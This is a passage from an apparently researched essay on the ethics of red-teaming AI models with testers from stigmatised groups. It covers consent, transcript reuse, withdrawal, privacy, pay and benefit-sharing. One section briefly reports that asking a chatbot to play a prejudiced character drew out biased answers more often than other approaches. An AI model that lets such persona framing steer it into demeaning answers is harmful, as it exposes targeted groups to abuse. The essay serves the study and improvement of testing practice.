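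The two sides disagreed about what the donors had accepted. The consent form's stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia. According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, however, the researchers mentioned only diabetes to the donors and obtained no written consent. But *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native) reports that everyone signed the form. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes that the university's ethics board had approved studies of both conditions. Donors said that nobody had made this clear, and that they would have refused because mental illness carried a heavy stigma. Markow denied any wrongdoing.

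The tribe and 52 of its members sued in early 2004. A trial judge dismissed both cases because the plaintiffs had not given enough facts to support the sums they sought. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in November 2008 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the consent was valid. The parties then settled before trial. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced in a joint statement on 21 April that the regents, who govern the state's public universities, had apologised and would return the blood. The regents also promised scholarships and joint work on health and education. They paid 41 members a total of $700,000, an average of about $17,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). In 2003 the members' lawyers had offered to settle for $45,000 each.

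A clearer form and an honest conversation could have prevented the dispute about schizophrenia, since each donor could have said yes or no. But even if every donor had knowingly agreed to the migration research, the papers would still have made claims about the origins of all the Havasupai, including people who gave no blood and had no chance to refuse. Removing the donors' names would not have solved this problem. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that American rules on human subjects do not cover research on samples that nobody can link to a person, yet a group can still suffer stigma if the samples are still labelled with its name.

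Asking the tribe as well as its members for permission was not enough. The tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990, but the tribe had no way to find out that researchers had gone beyond this permission and stop them.

### Community permission

Some tribes now have ways to require consent from the community as well as from individuals. For *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, Garrison and Carroll (2023) interviewed 42 tribal leaders, health professionals and policy experts between 2016 and 2018. Several described tribal review boards, which examine a proposal before a university's board will approve it. Others described contracts that bar researchers from reusing data without going back to the tribe, or that let the tribe read papers before publication. In one arrangement, the tribe and the university could each stop a project. The Navajo Nation suspended genetic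 research altogether in 2002. The interviews show what people close to the subject want and what some tribes do, but most interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and many tribal leaders had declined to take part.

One objection to community consent is that leaders may override the people they speak for. One tribal leader opposed letting leaders control the flow of information, telling Garrison and Carroll that this could hurt a whole population. Leaders may also share the majority's prejudices. A religious council, for example, might refuse to approve a study of gay believers in order to avoid embarrassment.

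Defenders of collective consent reply that community permission adds to personal consent and never replaces it. This fully answers one half of the objection, since nobody has to take part because a leader said yes. It is a weaker answer for the gay believer who wants to take part after the council has said no, because requiring community permission as well as his own gives others a way to stop him.

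The 2024 revision of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the best-known international code for medical research, also provides for both kinds of involvement. Under paragraph 6, researchers should engage with participants and their communities before, during and after a study. They may consult community representatives, but may not enrol anyone capable of consenting who has not freely agreed. The revision also expanded the protections for "some" people and groups who are more vulnerable than others. PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, objected that "some" could mislead, because everyone in a vulnerable situation should have protection. The objection applies to testers too. A gay man with a secure job and a supportive family risks much less by testing a model for homophobia than one whose landlord would evict him. The Declaration governs medical research and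 does not bind AI developers, but it is a useful standard for assessing their practice.

Community permission is harder to arrange for most of the groups that red-teaming concerns. Gay men, women and disabled people have no government, as the Havasupai do, that could sign on their behalf. Informal communities often depend on a few volunteers instead. In nine workshops with four online communities, including Wikipedia and a site for people recovering from addiction, Zent, Yong and colleagues (*Beyond the Individual*, 2025) found that the communities frequently relied on one person or a small group of "guardians" to protect them from harmful research. Guardians can object to a study on behalf of others, but they can hardly consent for every member of a large community.

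Such groups still have a collective interest in how red-teaming is done. A team that works out the most effective ways to make a model insult disabled people has written instructions for doing so, and a leak would harm disabled people who never heard of the test. McGee and colleagues propose a board to assess such harm to communities, but they report no trial of it. A developer could set up a panel from several organisations to review who will see the attacks, how the results will describe the group and what happens to the data afterwards.

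If the panel objected, the developer could not use the organisations' mailing lists or claim their support, and it would have to publish the objection. Individuals could still take part. This gives the panel less power than a tribal government has, which seems right for an unelected body. However, there is a good case for letting the panel block publication of the attacks themselves, because the risk from publication falls mainly on people who had no say.

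### What testers can know in advance

Informed consent is possible even though no one can predict exactly what a chatbot will answer. Doctors running a drug trial cannot predict which side effects a patient will have, but they can tell her which ones earlier patients had and how often. Similarly, the organiser of a red-team exercise can run a small pilot and then describe to applicants the worst answers, the most common ones and how often the model refused. The organiser can also pass on the Korean study's findings about distress. Applicants would learn more from this than from a warning that the content "may be offensive".

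Examples of the model's answers help applicants understand the risk, but reading them also exposes applicants to it. The organiser could first describe the answers in general terms and let applicants choose whether to see real ones. It could then ask applicants to explain in their own words what might happen and what they could do about it. An applicant who replies that the model will probably be polite because it is a commercial product has not understood the information she was given.

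The description will also go out of date. A tester who agreed to attack a chatbot that refuses most requests has not agreed to attack a new version with its safeguards switched off. The organiser should ask for consent again when the model changes in this way, and when it moves a tester from judging to attacking, from text to images, or from one stereotype to another. A tester may be willing to read insults about her religion but not about her body. Within a session, briefly asking whether she wants to continue after a bad answer would be enough, provided that saying "no" ends the task without loss of pay.

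### Transcripts, training and withdrawal

A transcript of a red-team session includes the tester's prompts, which may draw on painful memories. The developer may want to use the transcript to fix one model or train later ones, share it with other companies, or publish it. Anthropic, for example, released nearly 39,000 of its crowdworkers' attacks for other researchers to study.

One signature for "research purposes" would repeat the weakness of the Havasupai form. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, assessed 38 guidelines and found that some had the same problem. They were vague about reuse and suggested broad consent for "future research", so researchers could decide for themselves what this covered.

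Transcripts can also reveal things about the person who wrote them. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) discusses a project in which researchers hired crowdworkers to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot, then used the conversations to train safer models. The researchers also developed categories for the offensive language the workers typed, so someone with the data could infer which workers were most inclined to use a certain kind of abuse, or were best at it. Inferring that a Muslim tester was inclined to Islamophobic abuse because they had imitated an Islamophobe would be badly wrong and could harm them.

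Replacing names with numbers gives only partial protection. Kaushik and colleagues describe another team that trained models to predict which crowdworker, identified only by a number, had written a given text. If writing style can link two texts in a dataset, it may also link a transcript to something the tester has posted under her own name.

The developer should ask testers about each use of their transcripts separately. A tester might let the developer use her transcript to fix the current model but not publish it. Asking separately gives her no real choice if she loses the job by refusing the other uses.

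Withdrawal is more difficult, because stopping does not undo the use of what participants have already given. American research rules require researchers to tell participants only that they may stop at any time without penalty. The Havasupai recovered their blood after almost two decades, but the papers that used it remained in print. Training a language model creates a similar problem, because deleting a tester's stored transcript does not reverse the changes it made to the model. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of numerical settings, which later examples change again, so no part of the finished model corresponds to one transcript.

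| When the tester withdraws | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Delete the transcript and its labels |
| After training a small filter on it | Delete it and train the filter again, usually at modest cost |
| After training a large language model on it | Delete the stored copy and leave it out of later training |
| After publishing it | Remove its own copy, but not the copies others have downloaded |

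The only certain way to remove a transcript's influence from a large model is to retrain the model without it, which few developers would pay to do for one tester. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that these have removed all of its influence. A developer that promises testers a right to withdraw "at any time" probably cannot keep that promise.

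A waiting period would be more honest. The developer could hold each transcript for, say, 30 days before training on it, and tell the tester the date after which withdrawal would have only a limited effect. This would leave time for her to reconsider and for any distress to appear. Developers usually test just before release and want to fix faults immediately, but they could start from a short description of the fault, which need not contain anyone's words, and keep the full transcript out of training until the period ended.

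### Disclosing a stigmatised identity

Identity-matched testing creates a risk before the testing begins, because a developer that wants gay testers has to ask applicants whether they are gay. Crowdwork vendors, payment companies and the developer's own staff may have access to the answers, including those of people who do not get the job. In the Korean study, as many as 97 people may have described how a stereotype had upset them but not taken part in the study. Screening applicants for trauma also collects information about their psychiatric symptoms.

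The applicant therefore needs to give consent twice, once before answering the screening questions and again before testing. European Union law supports this by treating data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as a special category, which organisations may process only on certain grounds, one of which is the person's explicit consent. Collecting less data protects applicants better than asking for consent, because few people read a consent request carefully when they are applying for work.

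A developer can collect less personal information by letting a trusted organisation check who is eligible. The organisation could give each eligible person a code, so that the developer would learn that the holder was, for example, a wheelchair user, but not her name. The organisation could also pay her, since a bank transfer from a known AI project would otherwise link her to it. It should delete the details of unsuccessful applicants promptly. This arrangement moves the privacy risk to the organisation, and some people would rather trust a distant company than a charity where they know the staff. Flicker and colleagues stress that peer researchers who handle private information need training in confidentiality, and the same is true of a charity's volunteers.

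Combinations of traits can identify people even without names. Rastogi and colleagues had about 21 raters for each combination of ethnicity, age and gender. Dividing them evenly among four categories of disability as well would have left about five in each group. In a red team of 20 people, nearly everyone would have a unique combination. A developer that wants to know whether Black and White testers judge an answer differently needs their ethnicity, but rarely needs to publish their age, city and occupation beside it.

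### Whether a tester is a research subject

At a university, an ethics board would normally check all of this beforehand. Red-teaming often gets no such check. In the United States, the Common Rule applies only to institutions that accept federal research money or have agreed to follow it, so it does not cover many companies. Even where it applies, it protects "human subjects", and a tester may not be one. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains and uses information, and a developer can say that the information it gets from testers is about the model.

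Kaushik and colleagues think that crowdworkers often should not count as research subjects. They argue that researchers sometimes label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves, so crowdworkers paid to do the same task should not count as subjects either. They add that colleagues on any project constantly produce information for one another. If that were enough to make someone a subject, every member of a research team would be one, which is absurd.

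Crowdworkers become research subjects when the researcher studies the workers themselves. In one example, some workers wrote ordinary questions about a passage while others tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and the researchers compared the two sets to see how the task had affected what people wrote. By the same test, the Korean participants were subjects, because the researchers measured their distress. The judges in STAR were fairly clearly subjects too, because the researchers compared their verdicts by race and gender. A person could read the same insults for a company that wanted only the labels without being a subject.

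The symmetry argument is less convincing for identity-matched testing because it depends on the researcher being able to do the task herself. A developer that recruits blind people to judge jokes about blindness does so because it thinks that its sighted staff cannot do the task as well, or have no standing to do it. Some of the questions testers answer are also partly about them, such as "Would this answer harm you?", whereas "Does this answer break rule 4?" is about the answer. Rastogi and colleagues asked their raters about harm to themselves and harm to others, and questions about harm to the rater gather personal information even when the developer records the reply as a label on an image. Kaushik and colleagues do not consider this case, but their distinction suggests that such testers are often human subjects.

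Institutions disagree about which studies the rules on ethics review cover. Kaushik and colleagues quote one American college that may exclude interviews about products or policies, and a university whose guidance covers almost any published study that involves interacting with people. Of 703 papers using crowdwork at the main conferences on language technology between 2015 and 2020, only 14 described an ethics review or an exemption from one.

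A board has to certify an exemption; researchers may not grant it themselves. One of the exemptions covers "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, if the records do not readily identify them or if disclosure would not reasonably damage their job prospects or reputation, among other things. Red-teaming by stigmatised people fits this exemption poorly, because a task as upsetting as the one in the Korean study is hard to call benign, and disclosing who took part could do the damage that the rule describes.

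Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can hire workers, collect their responses and release the responses with anonymous numbers, without analysing the workers. A second team can then study the workers from the released data without meeting them. Neither team may need a review, although a single team that did both would. By the time the second team starts, it is too late to protect the workers from the task, because they have already done it. A research group could also split its own project this way. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the definition to researchers who release information about people they have dealt with, and asking boards to assess related studies together. They concede that this is difficult in a field where researchers often think of their questions after collecting the data.

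They do not want to classify all crowdworkers as research subjects, and would rely on employment law and workplace safety rules for the rest. This is reasonable in principle, since a counsellor or a paid break is as useful to a worker as to a subject. But many crowdworkers are independent contractors, to whom much of employment law does not apply, so they can end up with little protection from either system.

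Ethics review would not solve every problem even if it covered them. The university's board had approved the schizophrenia research on the Havasupai. McGee and colleagues report the criticism that boards protect institutions from liability, and Flicker and colleagues found that most boards consider risks to individuals but not to communities. Zent and colleagues mention a project on Linux, the free operating system, in which an ethics board and the Linux community disagreed about whether the study involved human subjects. The community's trust in the researchers collapsed.

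A developer can avoid much of the argument by having its plan reviewed on the basis of what testers will see and disclose, whatever their legal status. The reviewers should include people from the groups concerned who have no stake in the product. They should see the consent wording, the list of planned uses for the transcripts and the pilot results before recruitment begins, while the developer can still change the plan.

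## Paid and unpaid testing

Reviewers of a plan to recruit testers also have to consider the fee. Ethics boards have often worried about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it impairs a person's judgement of the risks. But paying too little can be exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone, even if they agree. Cutting a fee to avoid undue inducement can therefore cause exploitation. For example, a tester who badly needs money may accept $10 for a session that would otherwise have paid $40, even though she has to read the same insults.

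### What a payment is for

Reviewers can avoid some of this conflict by asking what each part of a payment is for. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of payment in medical trials. Reimbursement covers what people spend to take part, such as a train fare. Compensation is for their time and inconvenience. An incentive is any further payment, which researchers offer only to persuade people to join. In an American survey of 610 research ethics professionals, 97% thought it acceptable to reimburse healthy volunteers, but only 58% thought it acceptable to motivate them with incentives.

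Al and colleagues would limit incentives, provisionally to 100 euros, but they do not apply this limit to reimbursement or compensation. Their main concern is that a large sum can make people act against their will, even if they fully understand the risks. Someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly wants to refuse may still be unable to turn down the money. They argue that a small incentive exploits no one, because nobody has a claim to one, but that underpaying people for their time can be exploitative.

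Suppose a developer offers testers £30 an hour for three hours, plus a £200 bonus for signing up. A board that feared the offer was irresistible could ask the developer to drop the bonus. Cutting the hourly rate instead would take away money that testers earn for their work.

This does not remove the pressure entirely, because for a person with no income, £90 in fair wages may be as hard to refuse as a £90 bonus. Al and colleagues accept that compensation can also work as an incentive. They also admit there is little evidence about how payment affects voluntariness, and suggest checking whether people who receive larger incentives drop out or regret their decision more often. A red-team organiser could easily ask testers a week later whether they regret taking part.

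They also reject the idea that joining a trial is just another job, partly because most jobs require a skill and letting researchers test a drug on your body does not. But people who have faced a stereotype may be better at recognising it, which is why developers recruit them. By this reasoning, red-teaming is closer to work than a drug trial is, and developers have less excuse for treating the fee as a token of thanks.

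### Whether higher pay clouds judgement

The best direct test of undue inducement comes from medicine. *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (Halpern, Volpp and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments inside real trials, one comparing ways to stop smoking and the other testing a way to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly varied how much they offered each patient to join.

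| Trial | Payment offered | Patients who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | $0 | 47 of 216 (21.8%) |
| Stopping smoking | $200 | 78 of 217 (35.9%) |
| Stopping smoking | $500 | 104 of 221 (47.1%) |
| Walking in hospital | $0 | 98 of 216 (45.4%) |
| Walking in hospital | $100 | 102 of 212 (48.1%) |
| Walking in hospital | $300 | 92 of 214 (43.0%) |

Money clearly increased enrolment in the smoking trial but made no significant difference in the walking trial. The increase does not show that the offer was undue, since incentives are meant to persuade people. To test for undue inducement, the researchers asked patients to rate the risk of taking part on a ten-point scale. If money impairs people's judgement, larger offers should disproportionately increase willingness to join among those who see a high risk. Both trials ruled out an effect of the size the researchers were looking for.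 Patients who were offered more did not spend significantly less time on the risk sections of the consent form, understand the trial less well or feel more coerced. Larger offers also did not have a disproportionate effect on patients with low incomes.

Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, reanalysed the same data and found that incentives were associated with a smaller enrolment gap between Black and White patients. So a low fee may keep out some of the people a developer most wants to hear from.

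These trials were not much like red-teaming. Patients might have benefited from the treatment, and nobody asked them to provoke insults about themselves. They also decided only once, when they enrolled, while a tester must decide after every bad answer whether to go on. The results therefore support offering a decent fixed fee, but are weak evidence about schemes that pay more to people who continue.

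In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Many of the students could first choose between a video that argued for eating the insects and one that argued against it. The higher offer raised the share who chose the video in favour from 81.2% to 88.7%, so money affected which information people looked for.

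After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then give the lowest price they would now accept. A student who had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes of this kind, compared with just under a tenth at $30. The offer might have influenced the later prices. When Ambuehl corrected for this, the higher payment increased the losses as well as the gains. But however heavily he weighted the losses, he found no case for allowing the deal at $3 and forbidding it at $30. A second experiment, in which 406 people decided whether to risk losing €100 in return for €20 to €80, led to the same conclusion.

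If this holds for red-teaming, lowering the wage does not make an overly distressing test acceptable. The organiser should make the test safer or abandon it. However, disgust at a mealworm passes quickly, and neither experiment measured lasting psychological harm.

Payment can also tempt people to hide facts that would exclude them. Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, offered places in an online survey to 2,275 American adults. They estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of ineligible people lied to qualify when offered money, but larger payments did not lead to more lying. A red-teaming applicant who needs the fee may therefore conceal symptoms of trauma, and a smaller fee might not stop her. It would be better to pay everyone who completes the screening and to offer those with symptoms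 a safer task at the same rate, so that they lose nothing by being honest.

### Insecure work for peer researchers

When peer researchers complain about money, it is mostly because their pay is low, irregular or unequal. MacKinnon, Guta and colleagues (2021), in *The Political Economy of Peer Research*, interviewed 34 people and found that projects paid them in very different ways. Some were satisfied with their pay and treatment, while others described short-term casual work or difficulty combining wages with disability support. MacKinnon and colleagues concluded that peer research sometimes adds to the injustice it is supposed to challenge.

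These are the same 34 Toronto interviews that Ross and colleagues used to study disrespect and tokenism, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Together they show how money and disrespect can be connected. One peer researcher was punched in the face and had his phone stolen while working on a study that required a phone. He never claimed the cost of a new one, which an expenses policy might have covered, because the research team treated the theft as his fault and questioned whether it could trust him with sensitive information.

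In *'Peer' work as precarious*, Greer, Bungay and colleagues (2020) studied people in British Columbia who used drugs and worked in services for other drug users. They found that the jobs were unstable, with inadequate wages and few benefits, and that the workers were reluctant to exercise their rights or negotiate. This was service work rather than research, but the reluctance matters for red-teaming too, since a developer cannot assume that a fee is fair just because no tester has asked for more.

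*Lived experience in mental health research in Ghana and Indonesia* (2025) describes peer researchers on casual, short-term contracts. Most had no other income, and none received welfare benefits. One in Indonesia had done two jobs for a while, sometimes working all night and paying for assistants, but was paid only as a peer researcher. Another thought that people with more research experience should earn more. The two complaints need different remedies. Paying everyone the same rate would not help someone who does twice the work, and paying by experience may favour people who have already had the most opportunities.

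Some academics also worry that money will attract the wrong people. *Opportunities and challenges in involving people with lived experience of inclusion health* (2023), a review of research with groups such as homeless people, quotes a concern that payment "may attract those in urgent need of cash" who do not intend to stay. The reviewers link this reluctance to pay participants to stigma. Researchers rarely distrust a colleague's motives for needing her salary. A developer can deal with early departures by paying for each completed session.

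### Benefits, tax and vouchers

British guidance on paying people who advise health researchers gives some idea of what fair pay might be. In *Guidance on payment for public partners*, the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder, offers £27.50 an hour for activities that need little preparation, £82.50 for half a day and £165 for a whole day.

Many British organisations follow the payment rates of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which stayed the same from 2009 until December 2025 and then rose by 10%. Prices rose by 61% over that period, according to *Why we updated our co-production payment rates (and what it means)* (Walker and Annand, 2026). The new NIHR rate of £27.50 an hour implies an old rate of £25, which would have had to rise to about £40 to keep up with inflation. Walker and Annand's research centre now pays £40 for an activity of about an hour,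 a rate that allows for the time people may need to recover after discussing a sensitive subject.

A good rate can still cause problems for a tester on welfare benefits. Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), a children's hospital in London, explains the rules in its *Payments Expenses and Costings Guidance*. People who receive Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work, must declare paid involvement on a form before it begins. Since 8 December 2025 they may earn up to £195.50 a week after tax and national insurance. At £27.50 an hour, a tester would reach that limit after about seven hours. A two-day event at £165 a day would exceed it, even if she did no other paid work that year.

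Organisers sometimes offer shopping vouchers to avoid the problem, but the hospital warns that benefits offices may treat vouchers as earnings. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) makes the same point in *Payment in co-production* (2024) and has called for a government review of the rules. The hospital's guidance also lets people decline payment or ask for less, which can help them protect their benefits. But a developer that encouraged disabled testers to waive their fees would be getting cheaper work from the people the rules already disadvantage. The developer could instead spread the sessions over several weeks and pay for independent benefits advice before anyone signs up.

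ARC East of England's *Public Contributor Payment Guide* (2026), from a regional health research collaboration, explains that Britain's tax authority is unlikely to treat payments to members of the public who help researchers as earnings for payroll tax. Anything above a person's reasonable expenses may still be taxable, and she may have to report it herself. Repaying exact expenses against receipts affects neither tax nor means-tested benefits. The guidance is about public contributors to research, so a company that hires testers cannot assume the same treatment. Its testers may be employees or self-employed, depending on the contract and the country.

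Payment records can also expose testers. The MRC will write to a benefits office to explain what someone has done, which helps most people. But in identity-matched testing, a letter stating that a man tested a model for homophobia would suggest that he is gay. The letter should describe the work as software testing and give no more detail than the rules require.

Getting the money to people can also be difficult. ARC East of England pays only by bank transfer, after the person fills in a registration form. That excludes anyone without a bank account, and people often need identity documents to open one. A trans tester whose documents carry a former name may have to reveal it to receive her fee. The University of Oxford's *Compensation and payment* recommends agreeing the method of payment with each person and paying for the time they spend on forms.

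Many people dislike vouchers even when vouchers do not affect their benefits. *Doing community-based research during dual public health emergencies (COVID and overdose)* (2023) describes peer researchers in British Columbia who objected to a plan to give survey respondents gift cards. They thought the plan implied that people who use drugs could not be trusted with cash. The team switched to cash and electronic transfers, which also let peer researchers be paid when they worked instead of waiting weeks for a pay cheque.

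But cash does not suit everyone. A peer researcher quoted in *I'm not a graduate or doctor, yet we are all together* (2026) said it could be risky to have a lot of cash just before the weekend while trying to use fewer drugs. The team offered to pay people earlier in the week, or hold their money until later, if they asked. In both projects, the people being paid knew about a problem that the researchers had not foreseen.

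Late payment can cancel out the benefit of a generous rate, because someone with no savings may have to borrow until the money arrives. The academics in Ghana and Indonesia faced long delays in getting funds from British universities. Developers that hire testers abroad through a vendor could have similar delays. They should send the vendor the money before the work starts and set a date by which every tester must receive it.

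### The effective hourly rate

An advertised rate can conceal unpaid time. A better measure is the effective hourly rate, which is total pay divided by all the time the work requires:

effective hourly rate = total pay ÷ (screening + training + testing + recovery + administration)

Expenses should be left out of the total, because a train fare is not income.

Kim and colleagues paid each Korean participant $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, which is $15.20 to $19.00 an hour. The fee covered training, testing and debriefing, but not the screening survey. If the survey took 20 minutes, counting it lowers the rate to between $13.41 and $16.29. If a participant also needed half an hour to recover afterwards, counting that time lowers the rate to between $11.40 and $13.41. An organiser who counted only the 45 minutes of red-teaming could have advertised more than $50 an hour.

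Applicants who are turned down earn nothing for their time unless the organiser pays for screening. If screening took 20 minutes each, the Korean study's unsuccessful applicants, up to 97 people, would have given up to about 32 hours unpaid. A short first questionnaire about age and availability would reduce this, and the organiser could then pay the smaller group it asks about discrimination or trauma.

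Payment policies differ most in how they treat training. ARC East of England pays £27.50 an hour for preparation and meetings but normally nothing for training. PIRU, another British research unit, sets rates of £27.50 an hour for training and £35 for other involvement in its *Payment, recognition and reward policy* (2026). Someone who did two hours of training and four hours of work would receive £110 from ARC, or £18.33 an hour, and £195 from PIRU, or £32.50 an hour, although the hourly rates for the work itself differ by only £7.50.

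Recovery time is harder to measure, since one tester may forget a session at once and another may need the whole evening to recover. Walker and Annand solve this by including an allowance for recovery in everyone's rate. Someone who is paid £40 for an hour's work and needs another half an hour to recover effectively earns £26.67 an hour, close to the standard British rate. This is also kinder than asking testers to prove how upset they were, and it gives them no reason to exaggerate.

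Applicants can use the effective rate to compare two offers, and reviewers can use it to see whether a developer has kept its costs down by leaving people's time out of the calculation. Whether the rate is fair depends on local wages for work of similar skill and strain, so a fair rate in Seoul may be unfair in London.

### Payment by time and payment by success

The STAR researchers paid people for their time. A company can instead offer a bounty, a payment for each fault a tester finds. Bounties are familiar in computer security, where they reward skill and cost nothing if nobody finds a fault. They are also less troubling there, because a tester looking for leaked passwords does not have to read abuse about herself.

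A bounty pays testers for each fault they find, so a tester looking for prejudice has to draw another insult from the model to be paid again. The Korean participants averaged 2.6 successful attacks, so a bounty that cost the researchers the same $38 per participant would have paid about $14.60 per success. A tester who felt upset after her second success would have given up the chance of another $14.60 by stopping. The participant who left early would probably have been paid less, and the man whose attacks all failed would have received nothing.

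Bounties also become harder on testers as models improve. If a developer's changes made attacks succeed only a third as often, testers would need about two and a quarter hours to earn what used to take 45 minutes. They would see the same number of harmful answers but spend three times as long imitating people who despise them. The developer could raise the bounty to compensate, but testers who needed the income would still have a reason to keep going.

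A bounty can also make the findings worse. In the Korean study, testers succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts when they asked the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and in 7 of 16 when they asked it to report what society thinks. At $14.60 per success, they would have earned about $10 per attempt with the first approach and about $6 with the second, so they would have had good reason to abandon the second. But an ordinary user may be more likely to ask what employers think of regional graduates than to ask a chatbot to play a snobbish interviewer.

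Someone must also decide what counts as a success. If the testers decide, they can earn more by calling doubtful answers harmful. If other people decide, a tester's income depends on judgements that members of the same group often disagree about. A disabled tester could lose her fee because the judge did not find a pitying answer offensive.

Paying testers by time avoids these problems, though a developer may pay for sessions that find nothing, and some testers may make little effort. The developer can reduce the risk of low effort by agreeing with testers in advance what a session involves, such as several serious attempts with a written explanation of each answer. If the developer wants to reward unusually good work, it could divide a bonus equally among all the testers, so that no one's income depends much on provoking another insult.

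### Unpaid testing

The more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON in 2023 were unpaid but competed for points, so they had some of the same reasons to continue as people working for a bounty. The organisers could almost certainly have afforded to pay them. Paying each volunteer the MRC's £27.50 for an hour's work would have cost about £55,000, or less than £7,000 for each of the eight developers whose models they tested.

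That does not make the event exploitative for everyone. Many people go to a hacker conference to learn and compete, and a software engineer who spends an hour on a puzzle there is in a different position from a disabled person whom a company asks to make its model express contempt for disabled people. Unpaid testing is more unfair when the work is distressing, the company needs it and the volunteer has little money.

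Unpaid work is easiest to defend when a community runs a test for its own purposes. An organisation of blind people, for example, might want to know which chatbots to recommend to its members. The members would choose the questions, decide when to stop and use the results themselves, so their work would resemble campaigning or serving on a committee, which people often do without pay. Taking a developer's money might make others doubt the recommendation, and wages could put some members' welfare benefits at risk. If such organisations had to pay every tester, poor ones might be unable to run a test.

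Even then, the organisation should cover expenses and check who is missing from the test. Walker and Annand point out that when payment is too low, only people with financial security can afford to take part. A test by retired professionals may miss the faults that matter most to blind people looking for work. If the organisation can raise some money, it could offer every tester a fee and let those who prefer to volunteer decline it, without asking anyone to prove they are poor.

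The case for unpaid work fails if a developer sets the questions or needs the results for its product, because the volunteers are then doing the developer's work. It also fails if others earn wages for the same task. A good cause does not justify the difference, since the paid staff may believe in it just as strongly. Promises of future change are also a poor substitute for wages. If the promises come to nothing, as they did for some of the peer researchers in Toronto, people who were paid at least have their wages.

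A test can begin as a community's own project and later become work for a company. If a developer reads the blind organisation's results and asks its members to repeat the test on a new model, the developer is commissioning work and should pay for it, including the time spent training new testers. The members are not obliged to repeat the test unpaid because they volunteered the first time.

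## Who owns the results and who benefits from them

Fair wages pay testers for their time, but a red-team exercise also produces things that the developer keeps. The developer can train models on the transcripts for years, and its staff may publish a paper about them. The product may become safer, which makes it worth more to businesses that want predictable chatbots. The developer can also tell customers and governments that it took care. Gillespie and colleagues describe red-teaming partly as a way of reassuring the public and investors. When OpenAI announced Sora, its video generator, in early 2024, it featured its red-teaming prominently on the launch page.

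Employers normally own what their workers produce, and a builder who has been paid does not own part of the house. A developer could reasonably refuse one tester a share of the profits on these grounds, but the results of a test for prejudice also describe people who were not paid. Testers may also draw on knowledge that their community built up, such as which polite phrases are really insults. That alone does not create a debt, since a Welsh translator owes nothing to other speakers of Welsh. The community's stronger claims are to see the findings about it, to correct mistakes and to learn whether the developer fixed the faults.

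Benefit-sharing is an agreed return of money, knowledge, credit or practical change to the people who made the research possible. Indigenous peoples have written some of the most detailed rules for it, often after outsiders profited from their knowledge.

### Hoodia and rooibos

The San of southern Africa, who number about 100,000, have long eaten a succulent called Hoodia to stave off hunger. In *Hot air over Hoodia*, Wynberg describes how South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredients in 1997 and licensed them to Phytopharm, a British company. Phytopharm then made a deal with the drug company Pfizer. The San knew nothing about it until 2001. The council had told Phytopharm that the San "no longer existed". Wynberg had found the patent herself and campaigned against it.

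After press coverage and political pressure, the council agreed in 2003 to give the San 8% of the payments it received when development reached agreed targets, and 6% of its royalties. Both percentages applied to the council's income, so the companies gave up none of their profits. *Sharing the crumbs with the San*, by GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, put the San's share at less than 0.003% of net sales, or less than $30,000 for every billion dollars.

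The sales never came, because Pfizer dropped the drug in 2003 and Unilever, which wanted to use Hoodia in diet drinks, withdrew in 2008 over doubts about safety and effectiveness. By 2010 the San's trust had received about $100,000. *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, estimates the development payments alone at $1 million to $1.5 million.

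A 2019 agreement on rooibos, a South African herbal tea, avoided this problem by charging the industry a levy on tea that companies were already selling, set at 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The South African Government reported that the levy raised just over 12.2 million rand in its first year, which was split equally between trusts set up by a San council and a council of the Khoi, a related people.

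But the rooibos agreement did less for small-scale tea growers. *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, 2025) draws on decades of participatory action research with these farmers and others. The farmers receive 5% of the benefits, which would be about $35,000 of the roughly $700,000 the levy raises each year, and they also have to pay the levy. Some do not accept that the councils represent them, and others do not identify as Khoi or San.

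A developer that promised a community a share of the profits from a safer model would repeat the weakness of the Hoodia deal, because nobody could tell how much of the profit came from the test. A fixed sum due when testing ends would be easier to calculate and enforce. The rooibos farmers' experience suggests that the developer should also ask who the recipient represents and how it will spend the money.

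### The San Code

A 2010 paper based on the DNA of four San people did more to provoke the San Code of Research Ethics than the Hoodia dispute, which taught San leaders to negotiate over benefits. The paper included conclusions that San leaders considered private and insulting. In The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*, a lawyer who helped draft the code calls the paper a "massive catalyst".

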